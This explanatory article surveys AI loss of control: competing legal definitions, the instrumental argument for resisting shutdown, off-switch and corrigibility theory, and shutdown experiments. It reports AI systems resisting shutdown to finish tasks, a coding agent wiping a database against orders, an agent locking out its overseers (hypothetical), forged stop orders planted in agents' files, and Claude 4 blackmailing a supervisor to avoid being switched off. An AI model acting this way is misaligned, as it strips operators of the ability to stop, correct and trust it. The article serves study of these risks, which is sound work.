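# Uncontrollable AI: whether there is a point at which systems stop taking orders, and whether it could be reversed

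## Control, orders and loss of control: what the words mean

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The phrase began in research papers and has since entered law. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe both in a survey for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Lawmakers and researchers define the term differently, though, so a coding tool ignoring an instruction counts as loss of control under some definitions, while under others loss of control has never happened.

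### Agents, weights and the means of control

An AI model is a program that a developer trains by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program performs well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance, and thousands can run from the same weights. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can carry out a task over many steps with little human input. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds that an agent may delegate tasks to other agents.

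People ordinarily control an agent by telling it what to do. They can also set its permissions, which determine the accounts, files and machines it may use. The developer can retrain the model, changing its weights so that later instances behave differently, and whoever runs the computers can switch the instances off. Only instruction needs the agent's cooperation. The other methods can work on an agent that disregards orders, as long as somebody still controls the accounts, the weights or the power switch.

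Developers can switch off or retrain only the copies of a model they have access to. Switching off stops the instances on one set of machines, but the file containing the model's weights survives, as do any instances elsewhere. Retraining changes only one copy of that file. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download therefore can't switch off or retrain the copies other people make. Casper and Mindermann describe the risks of such open-weight models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release.

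Oversight means watching and judging what a system does. It differs from control because it can exist without any power to intervene. For example, a night guard with a wall of screens but no telephone can oversee a building without controlling it.

### Three conditions

An order that has no effect on an AI system can indicate any of three conditions, which differ greatly in severity. The mildest is disobedience, in which the system ignores an order it has received. In a loss of control, people can no longer enforce an order that the system ignores. In an irreversible loss of control, they can never regain that ability, because no available action would restore it without sacrifices people could not bear.

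An AI system can disobey an order while its operators still have control of it, if they can stop it by other means. Imagine a shipping firm whose agent emails delivery notices to customers. A clerk tells it to stop, but the agent interprets the order as applying to only one customer and keeps emailing the others. The clerk then cancels its access to the mail server, and the notices stop within a minute.

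Loss of control can also be reversible. Suppose a hospital gives an agent administrator rights over its network. While tidying up old accounts, the agent deletes those of the staff who could overrule it, and it then disregards an order to stop reassigning beds. For two days nobody in the hospital can stop it. On the third day the company that houses the servers cuts the power. Technicians then rebuild the network from backups, which is expensive and unpleasant but gives the hospital control again.

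If the agent had kept following every order after it deleted those accounts, the hospital would still have lost control on the day of the deletion, and might have found out months later or never. Control is an ability, and people can lose it at a time when they have no need to use it. Stix and colleagues make a similar point when they call loss of control a "creeping problem", meaning that the moment it happened may be hard to identify.

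Control also always belongs to someone in particular, so one party can lose control of a system that still obeys another. If a thief copies the weights of a company's AI model and runs a hundred instances on rented machines, the instances may do everything he asks, but the company cannot instruct, retrain or switch off any of them.

An irreversible loss of control need not be a disaster. A hobbyist who publishes the weights of a small model that writes limericks may have no way to recall the copies, but this does little harm.

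The word "disobedience" implies nothing about motive, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to fix it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment in a brief of September 2026. In the passages that appear in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, it says that a system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, like the shipping agent, and that greater competence often reduces such failures. Misalignment is harder to fix because a capable system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, and greater competence can strengthen the unwanted behaviour by making the system better at reaching that goal.

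### Published definitions

Five documents with some official or scientific standing define loss of control. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. The EU's code of practice, also from 2025, spells out developers' duties under the EU AI Act. The UN panel's wording comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN press release for its September brief. The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment backed by 29 national governments, and the table gives its 2025 wording. The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to draw up.

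| Document | What has to have happened | Does it require "no clear path to regaining control"? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A system acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, exceeds its intended scope or subverts shutdown, among other triggers | No |
| EU code of practice | Humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| UN panel's brief | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system | No |
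| International AI Safety Report | One or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus | Advanced systems operate outside human control | Yes |

The bill's definition is the loosest of the five. Any one of its triggers is enough, and disobedience is one of them, so the shipping agent that sent a few unwanted emails would meet it.

Whether a case fits the EU and UN definitions depends largely on the word "reliably". Stix and colleagues point to a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user could not reliably direct the agent, so the EU definition, read literally, covers the case. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters intended this, since the code reserves "systemic risk" for harms with a significant impact on the EU market. The safety report's definition does not cover the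 case, because regaining control was simple.

The phrase "no clear path to regaining control" is stricter but does not mean irreversible. People lost in a cave may have no clear path out and still escape. As Stix and colleagues note, the wording leaves open whether a recovery that is possible but extremely difficult and costly would count. None of the five definitions singles out the condition in which recovery is impossible, even though arguments about catastrophe depend mostly on it.

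The word "anyone's" in the safety report's definition also excludes a stolen model, because the thief still controls it. The Singapore text presumably excludes it too, since it refers to "human control" and a thief is human. Casper and Mindermann count scenarios in which people passively cede control as well as those in which AI systems undermine it. In the 2026 definition, they also dropped the 2025 edition's qualifying example of an advanced system, which was artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans).

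These differences explain some apparent disagreements about fact. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference afterwards, according to the Hindustan Times. The newspaper also cites a count by the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. But Casper and Mindermann, in a text also dated July 2026, relay the safety report's judgement that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control. Both statements can be true, because Russell and the Centre are counting occasions when a system escaped its operators' direction, while the safety report's judgement is about losses of control that nobody could reverse.

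### Apollo's grading by severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues concluded that no single definition was adequate. They instead searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system might cause a harmful outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions, those in the bill, the EU code, the safety report and the Singapore Consensus. For 12 of these, they could estimate the cost of the outcome, using either a published figure for a similar disaster or their own rough calculation.

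They then placed the 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing the system from doing more and halting any process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones back up.

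This gives three bands. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this band. In one of them, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports barely function, and people eventually pull the machines offline. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios fall in this band, and all of them end in human extinction. Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict bands, so the wiped database counts as a deviation.

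The line between deviation and bounded loss is a sum of money. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set the level at which a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event at $1 billion in losses, which Stix and colleagues adjust for inflation to about $1.4 billion. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

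An outcome that costs $550 trillion, the maximum on the scale, scores 100. The $1.4 billion line falls at 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores roughly 71. Since no scenario falls below the line, Stix and colleagues infer that writers do not use "loss of control" for small events. That inference seems weak, because people who write detailed AI disaster scenarios tend to choose large disasters, even if the phrase also covers small ones.

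A more serious limit is that cost stands in for both severity and persistence, the chart's two axes, on the grounds that worse disasters and longer ones both cost more. Because the scenarios include so little information about persistence, Stix and colleagues used the same estimate for both, judging the two roughly equivalent in these cases. Every point must then lie on the diagonal, so the chart contains only one dimension of information. It cannot show a system that nobody can stop but that does little damage, such as the limerick model, or a ruinous one that an operator could switch off in a minute. Anyone who wants to know whether control could be regained needs a separate measure of persistence.

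Twelve scenarios is also a very small number, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented among them because it is easy to price. They left out human disempowerment, in which people gradually stop deciding anything important, because they considered it too uncertain. Casper and Mindermann count it as a route to loss of control, and it may never produce an event that can be priced.

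Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study, calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp". It is useful as an approximate guide, since a regulator has good reason to treat a wiped database differently from a collapsed power grid. But its bands grade damage rather than loss of control, so the hospital that could not stop its own agent for two days would be classed as a deviation, as would the shipping firm that never lost control. A scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* comes closer to grading control itself. It runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms.

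### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think most of this literature makes the mistake of describing a loss of control without first establishing what control people had. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. This definition mentions neither AI nor orders. Wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as control, because it would rise anyway, and neither does winning a fair lottery once, because the winner can't do so reliably. In their view, influence over things matters only so far as it helps people get what they want, since a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry.

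They use "entity" for whoever sets a goal, which may be a person, a company or a research community, and "system" for whatever the entity uses to reach it. Being in control requires four things. The entity must be able to set and change goals. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment puts in its way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must agree well enough with each other and with the main goal. Control fails when any of these conditions fails, and AI can undermine each one. A company may overestimate what its AI tools can do and set itself impossible targets. A biased recognition system may corrupt what the police perceive. Fake evidence may overwhelm a court. A customer-service chatbot may give discounts against its owner's policy.

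Chin and colleagues therefore argue that one has to ask who has lost control and at what level, rather than treat loss of control as a single event that either has or has not happened. In the hospital, the administrators had lost control of bed allocation while each nurse still controlled the care of her own patients. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, as in the overwhelmed court, where disruption is enough. Losses of this kind do not require anything like superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues hold that they have long been possible.

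It is right to ask who has lost control, as the case of the stolen model shows, but the definition is so broad that it creates a problem. If a court overwhelmed by fake documents has lost control in the same sense as an operator whose agent will not stop, the term no longer singles out the operator's problem, which is that nobody can enforce an order that has been given. Control can also come in degrees and still have a threshold, just as water can rise gradually behind a dam until it reaches the height at which the dam gives way. For AI systems, the threshold would be a level at which a small increase in capability, autonomy or numbers changes the outcome in kind. Whether one exists depends on how the systems behave, so no definition can settle it.

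Chin and colleagues differ most from the other writers on whether people need to control AI systems at all. They argue that it is often unclear how losing control of AI would lead to losing the ability to shape the world, as many authors assume it would, and that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. That hope could fail under their own third requirement, because people remain in control only while they can counter disturbances in the environment, and an AI system that nobody can stop is, in their terms, such a disturbance. People can plainly counter what the limerick model does, but whether they could counter a system that can plan around each countermeasure depends on how capable it is and whether it would resist being stopped.

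## Why a system might accept or refuse a stop order

If an agent ignores a stop order, people may still be able to stop it by cutting its power, but that becomes much harder if the agent also acts to keep the power on. Since at least 2008, writers on AI have argued that a capable system would have a reason to do so even if nobody had designed it to preserve itself.

### The instrumental argument

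A system that is off can do nothing more towards its goal. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent for coffee can avoid its off switch without fearing death, just by choosing whichever action makes the coffee most likely to arrive, because staying on usually helps. The same reasoning applies to a robot that sorts post or looks for a cure for cancer. Philosophers call staying on a convergent instrumental goal, "instrumental" because it is useful for reaching other goals and "convergent" because so many different goals lead to it. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012.

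Saying that a system "wants" or "prefers" something here need only mean that it reliably acts to bring that thing about. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that an agent that merely acts as if it had a goal raises the same worry as one that really has a goal.

The argument assumes that the system chooses its actions by their expected effect on a goal, knows that people could switch it off, and has some way of interfering. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, has no information about its off switch and no means of blocking it, so, as Thornley says, whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. The argument also assumes that shutdown would leave the goal less well achieved, which isn't the case for a robot that has already delivered the coffee it was sent to fetch. Finally, it assumes that nothing else the system values outweighs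 the benefit of staying on.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument depends mostly on this last assumption. An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent reach a goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A system that gave enough weight to human wishes might likewise accept shutdown even though staying on would help it finish its task. Bostrom's observation that staying on is useful for most goals survives this objection, but the prediction that most agents would resist shutdown needs a further premise about what else they value, and how much.

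### The off-switch game

Suppose a system cares only about what is good for a particular person but is unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this case as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$, which she knows and the robot does not. It can act without giving her a chance to intervene, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

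If she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting then gives the robot all the good outcomes of acting and none of the bad ones. It can never do worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks $U$ could be positive or negative. Her decision helps the robot because it carries information about $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than choosing the better of acting and switching off.

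People do make mistakes, so the general rule has to allow for them. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

and the robot waits when $\Delta$ is positive.

Imagine a household robot that proposes to clear out the garage. It is 90% sure that the boxes hold junk, in which case clearing them is worth +10 to the owner. There is a 10% chance that they hold the family photographs, and then the value is −50. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Now suppose the owner makes the wrong call with probability $e$, whatever is in the boxes. If the robot asks her first, a good clear-out goes ahead with probability $1-e$ and a disastrous one with probability $e$, so asking is worth

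$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.1 \times 50 \times e = 9 - 14e$$

This exceeds 4 only when $e$ is below 5/14, or about 36%, so it is worth asking even an owner who is wrong one time in three.

If the robot becomes 99% sure that the boxes hold junk, acting at once is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.4$e$, so it asks only if the owner's error rate $e$ is below about 5%. At 99.9%, the limit is about 0.5%. A robot that is 90% sure therefore defers to an owner who errs 10% of the time, but it stops deferring to her once it is more than about 97.8% sure. Its aim and her judgement are the same as before, and only its confidence has grown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the action's value defers only to a person who never errs.

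Acting without asking is not always a fault. If a robot is right to be 99% sure, acting on its own has an expected value of 9.4, compared with 8.86 for asking an owner who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The danger is confidence that the evidence doesn't support. A robot that is 99% sure when it ought to be 90% sure will act for an expected value of 4, when asking the same owner would have given 7.6. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use. In simulations, the value lost by keeping a robot deferential also rose with the number of actions it could choose from, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply the idea to general-purpose agents.

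Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed human error using bell-curve beliefs and one pattern of mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any pattern, so the dependence on error does not come from those assumptions. A more worrying extension, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. The robot then sometimes does best for a perfectly rational person by avoiding shutdown, because it has information that she lacks. Letting the two communicate a little can make the robot defer less. Capable systems will often know things that their operators do not, so this version seems closer to the real situation.

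The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that an off switch is meant for cases where every other safeguard has failed, including those meant to give the system the right values. The theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" if programmers get the robot's starting beliefs or its model of human values wrong, because the guarantee then no longer holds.

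### Corrigibility and the price of a button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford, assumes that the system's goal might be wrong. It defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

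Soares and colleagues studied a simplified version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. They wanted a goal that would make the agent shut down when someone pressed the button, without giving it any reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the agent to do its ordinary work until then, and any agents it built to obey the button too.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the right size for the reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 100 points to it and its programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can give up 10 points of work to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected score depends on the reward as follows.

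| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Pay to prevent a press | Pay to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **60** | 83 | 27 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | **150** | 101 | 189 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row. When the reward is too low, the agent does better by staying on, and when the reward is too high, it does better by getting itself shut down. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. They consider the second potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get someone to press it.

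Setting the reward equal to the value of the work solves the problem only for as long as that value stays the same. An agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose from shutdown. Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference therefore adjusts the reward as the agent's prospects change. If $U_N$ is the agent's score for ordinary work and $U_S$ its score for shutting down, the adjustment after an action $a$ is

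$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\,a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\,a]$$

In effect, this gives the agent a reward equal to what it would have expected to gain by carrying on. The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not give up any of its work just to change the chance of a press.

An agent whose goals are adjusted to compensate it for being shut down won't put any effort into keeping the shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the button takes any effort, the agent leaves that feature out, because it would be compensated for the bad shutdown that followed.

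The compensation can also lead the agent to press its own button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected score without a press is 10. The compensation for a press matches that figure, so the agent now scores 10 however the coin lands. With higher stakes, such an agent might take wild risks and arrange its own shutdown in every case but the best.

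Soares and colleagues thought penalties for manipulation would not help much, since an agent with a motive to manipulate would search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They wanted an agent without that motive but had no design for one. A decade later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a proof that no single reward score can meet all five of their criteria across a class of problems in which the agent can, among other things, switch itself off or rewrite its own reward.

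### Thornley's theorems

Thornley shows that these failures have a deeper cause than the reward scheme, using conditions on an agent's preferences instead of a particular formula. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. At first he assumes that this choice affects only the probability of a press.

He proves that an agent which prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and that an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. The proof requires six things of the agent:

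- Its preference between two options does not change when other options become available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
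- It does not care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, so Thornley next asks how common such agents could be. An agent that looks for facts, for example, might find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long run, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. When two runs are equally long, it prefers the one with more facts. If its preferences are transitive and complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or finds them exactly equal, it can be neutral about at most six of those pairs. For instance, if three facts in a short run are exactly as good as three in a long run, then four in a long run must be better than three in a short one. In at least 30 of the 36 pairs, the agent prefers one run to the other, and so has a preference about whether someone presses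 the button.

An agent might still lose more by tampering than it gains. In Thornley's remaining theorem, how much an agent will give up to prevent a shutdown depends on its patience. An agent that would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one will, on his assumptions, give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown and find the 101. More patient agents will give up more. An agent that can't wait for results is not much use, but the patience that makes an agent good at long tasks also makes it willing to give up more to stay on.

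*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that nobody in this model has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks. The request would be evidence that continuing might be disastrous. An agent that respected human wishes would also care whether it had defied one, so it would not meet the last of the six conditions.

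That reply is good for an agent that already takes human wishes seriously. It is less reassuring for an agent whose values are in doubt, and the button is meant for such agents. Thorstad answers that only a very badly disposed agent would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that nobody has shown that developers are likely to build one. But an agent with far milder faults could still refuse an order to stop sending emails.

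### Proposed escapes

Thornley uses his theorems to look for a solution, because an agent that can be trusted to leave the shutdown button alone must break at least one of their conditions. The simplest plan is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but he doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, or it might still tamper if it stood to gain enough. Training it to be impatient would also help, but would make it less useful.

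He has since pursued the more unusual idea of giving up completeness. Someone choosing between two very different careers may prefer neither, even after one employer adds a pound to the salary. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in the same way between runs of different lengths, but to prefer better results when runs are the same length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, in work from 2026 that Thorstad describes, trained agents to follow this pattern while collecting coins on small grids. The agents learned to choose the length of the game almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as that length allowed.

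Thorstad objects that the length of a run often matters. If stepping on a particular square extends the game and brings far more coins within reach, an ordinary agent steps on it, while one of these agents still chooses at random. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the longer game increases. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for keeping gaps in an agent's preferences and combining them with the uncertainty that the off-switch game relies on.

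In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson instead propose giving an AI the goal of shutting down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. The objection is that such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button (bottom row of the table above). Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

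Other designs try to repair the goal directly. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent meant to satisfy six criteria under stated conditions, provided its ordinary goal gives it no incentive concerning the button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to provide a method for converting any goal into one that meets four of the five criteria in the 2015 paper, with an extension for the remaining one, which concerns newly created agents. Even if these designs work on paper, developers have no dependable way of getting the chosen goal into a trained model.

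### Whether trained models fit the theory

The main objection to this body of work comes from the same gap between theory and training. The theorems apply to agents with settled preferences, and the language models behind today's agents may not have any. Developers train such a model without writing a goal into it, and the result may be a collection of habits that vary with the wording of a request. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents optimise goals in the way these arguments require.

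Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to connect the theory to training. They assumed that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards consistent with good performance in training, whatever those rewards imply in other situations. In a new situation where one option is shutdown and the others leave the agent with plenty to do, most of those sets of rewards favour staying on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, and his objection seems right. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and language models also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases.

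The theorems therefore state conditions under which an agent would resist shutdown, but don't predict that any particular model will. A model that fails those conditions because it has no stable goal might still ignore a stop order, either because its training rewarded finishing tasks or because it misread the order. Only shutdown experiments can show how often that happens. The objection may also weaken as agents improve. Customers want agents that stick to one aim through weeks of work and accept early losses for later gains, and training for those qualities would plausibly make a model more like the agents in Thornley's proofs.

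## What tests and incidents show about disobeyed orders

An AI agent can disobey an order for at least four reasons. It may have lost or misread the order. The order may have conflicted with another one. The agent may have pursued its task by means nobody had authorised or past the point where it should have stopped. Or it may have acted to prevent people from stopping it, as some agents would according to the theorems about shutdown buttons.

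The causes can combine. An agent ordered to finish a report might block its own shutdown so that it can finish. In that case, a conflict between orders has led it to avoid being stopped. Much of the argument over the experiments is about cases like this.

### Palisade's tests and Google DeepMind's reply

The best-known shutdown test comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model received a message that using the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

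Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had been given a task and nothing indicated that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Palisade hadn't told them to allow shutdown either, so these rates don't strictly measure disobedience. When it did, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt said that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task. The rate dropped to 2% only when the prompt said that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

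Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a less encouraging figure for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. Palisade varied the wording of the instructions and put them either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). So the two accounts probably describe different versions of the test.

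A team at Google DeepMind thought that unclear priorities explained the results. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so a run in which it looked around first and then complied did not count. By this measure, Gemini complied in 7% of runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when it was warned that it must comply. Compliance rose to 100% when the team told it that shutdown outranked every other instruction and explained how to comply, and stayed there when they added that a newer model would replace it.

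OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clarified instructions, in over 500 runs. All three models complied when the shutdown order arrived after they had finished the maths. A drive to survive should have caused disobedience there too, so a conflict between orders looks like the better explanation. In 33% of the runs where Gemini disobeyed without a warning, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Gemini disobeyed less often after a warning, but the share among those failures was 89%.

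A reader commenting on the post objected that the team had answered a different question. The reader argued that a model could obey a clear instruction and still have worked out that staying on would help it, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful act that might help. Someone replied that there was evidence only for a narrow reason to stay on, which is to finish the present task, and not for a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might produce. But the instrumental argument needs only the narrow reason, as in the example of the robot sent for coffee. DeepMind's result counts against a survival drive, but it shows only that instructions currently outweigh the incentive to stay on.

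Whether models obey also depends on how the instructions are worded. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its version of the test and found them less effective than its own. A stop order that needs the best phrasing is a poor safeguard, because operators in a hurry can't be expected to find it.

Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single task in which disobedience did no harm, and that with clear instructions the problem was largely confined to one of the thirteen models. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported a demonstration on a robot. Again, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. A one-week replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, did not settle whether models given clear instructions would resist again under greater pressure.

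### Stop orders to newer models

More recently, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when plainly told to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, they cut off recordings of agents at work partway, inserted a stop order and let a model respond. The 150 recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They tested seven models on each recording, using six wordings of the order at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that an order came from their operator, because a sensible agent ignores commands that strangers have planted in the files it reads.

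Models disobeyed orders in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, or roughly 1,200 times in all. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, had the highest rates, and disobeyed 18.2% of the plainest orders ("Stop now, please") on SWE-chat.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In another, they hid forged stop orders in the data that agents read during their tasks, and the agents were supposed to keep working. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

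| Model | Disobeyed, with signature check | Disobeyed, without check | Forged orders obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 obeyed every order it could check, ignored 23% of those it could not, and obeyed one forged order. Some of its disobedience when it could not check may have been caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely disobeyed but stopped for most of the forged orders, so anyone able to add a line to its files could halt its work. Across both sets of tasks, in 77% of the failures where the agent could not check the order, it kept working without formally refusing. An operator could not have told from this whether the agent distrusted the order or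 had overlooked it.

A separate model sorted the agents' stated reasons, which suggest several causes. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the failures involved suspicion of the order, mostly from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. In these cases the agents misread a genuine order. Kimi K3 also misread one when it was told to stop because its budget was nearly gone, and responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Other agents put the task first or said they had nearly finished, which is overreach, since the order had already ended the task. Suspicion can't explain most of the failures on SWE-chat, because 60.8% of them came after the agent had confirmed the signature. Stated reasons are only a rough guide to causes, though, and on SWE-bench the agents gave no reason in more than half the failures.

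ShutdownMod can't detect an agent that prevents the order from being sent, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever issuing one would get a perfect score. Other experiments give models a chance to do this. In one that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model was trying to avoid being stopped, although the experimenters had supplied both the planned shutdown and the information it used for blackmail.

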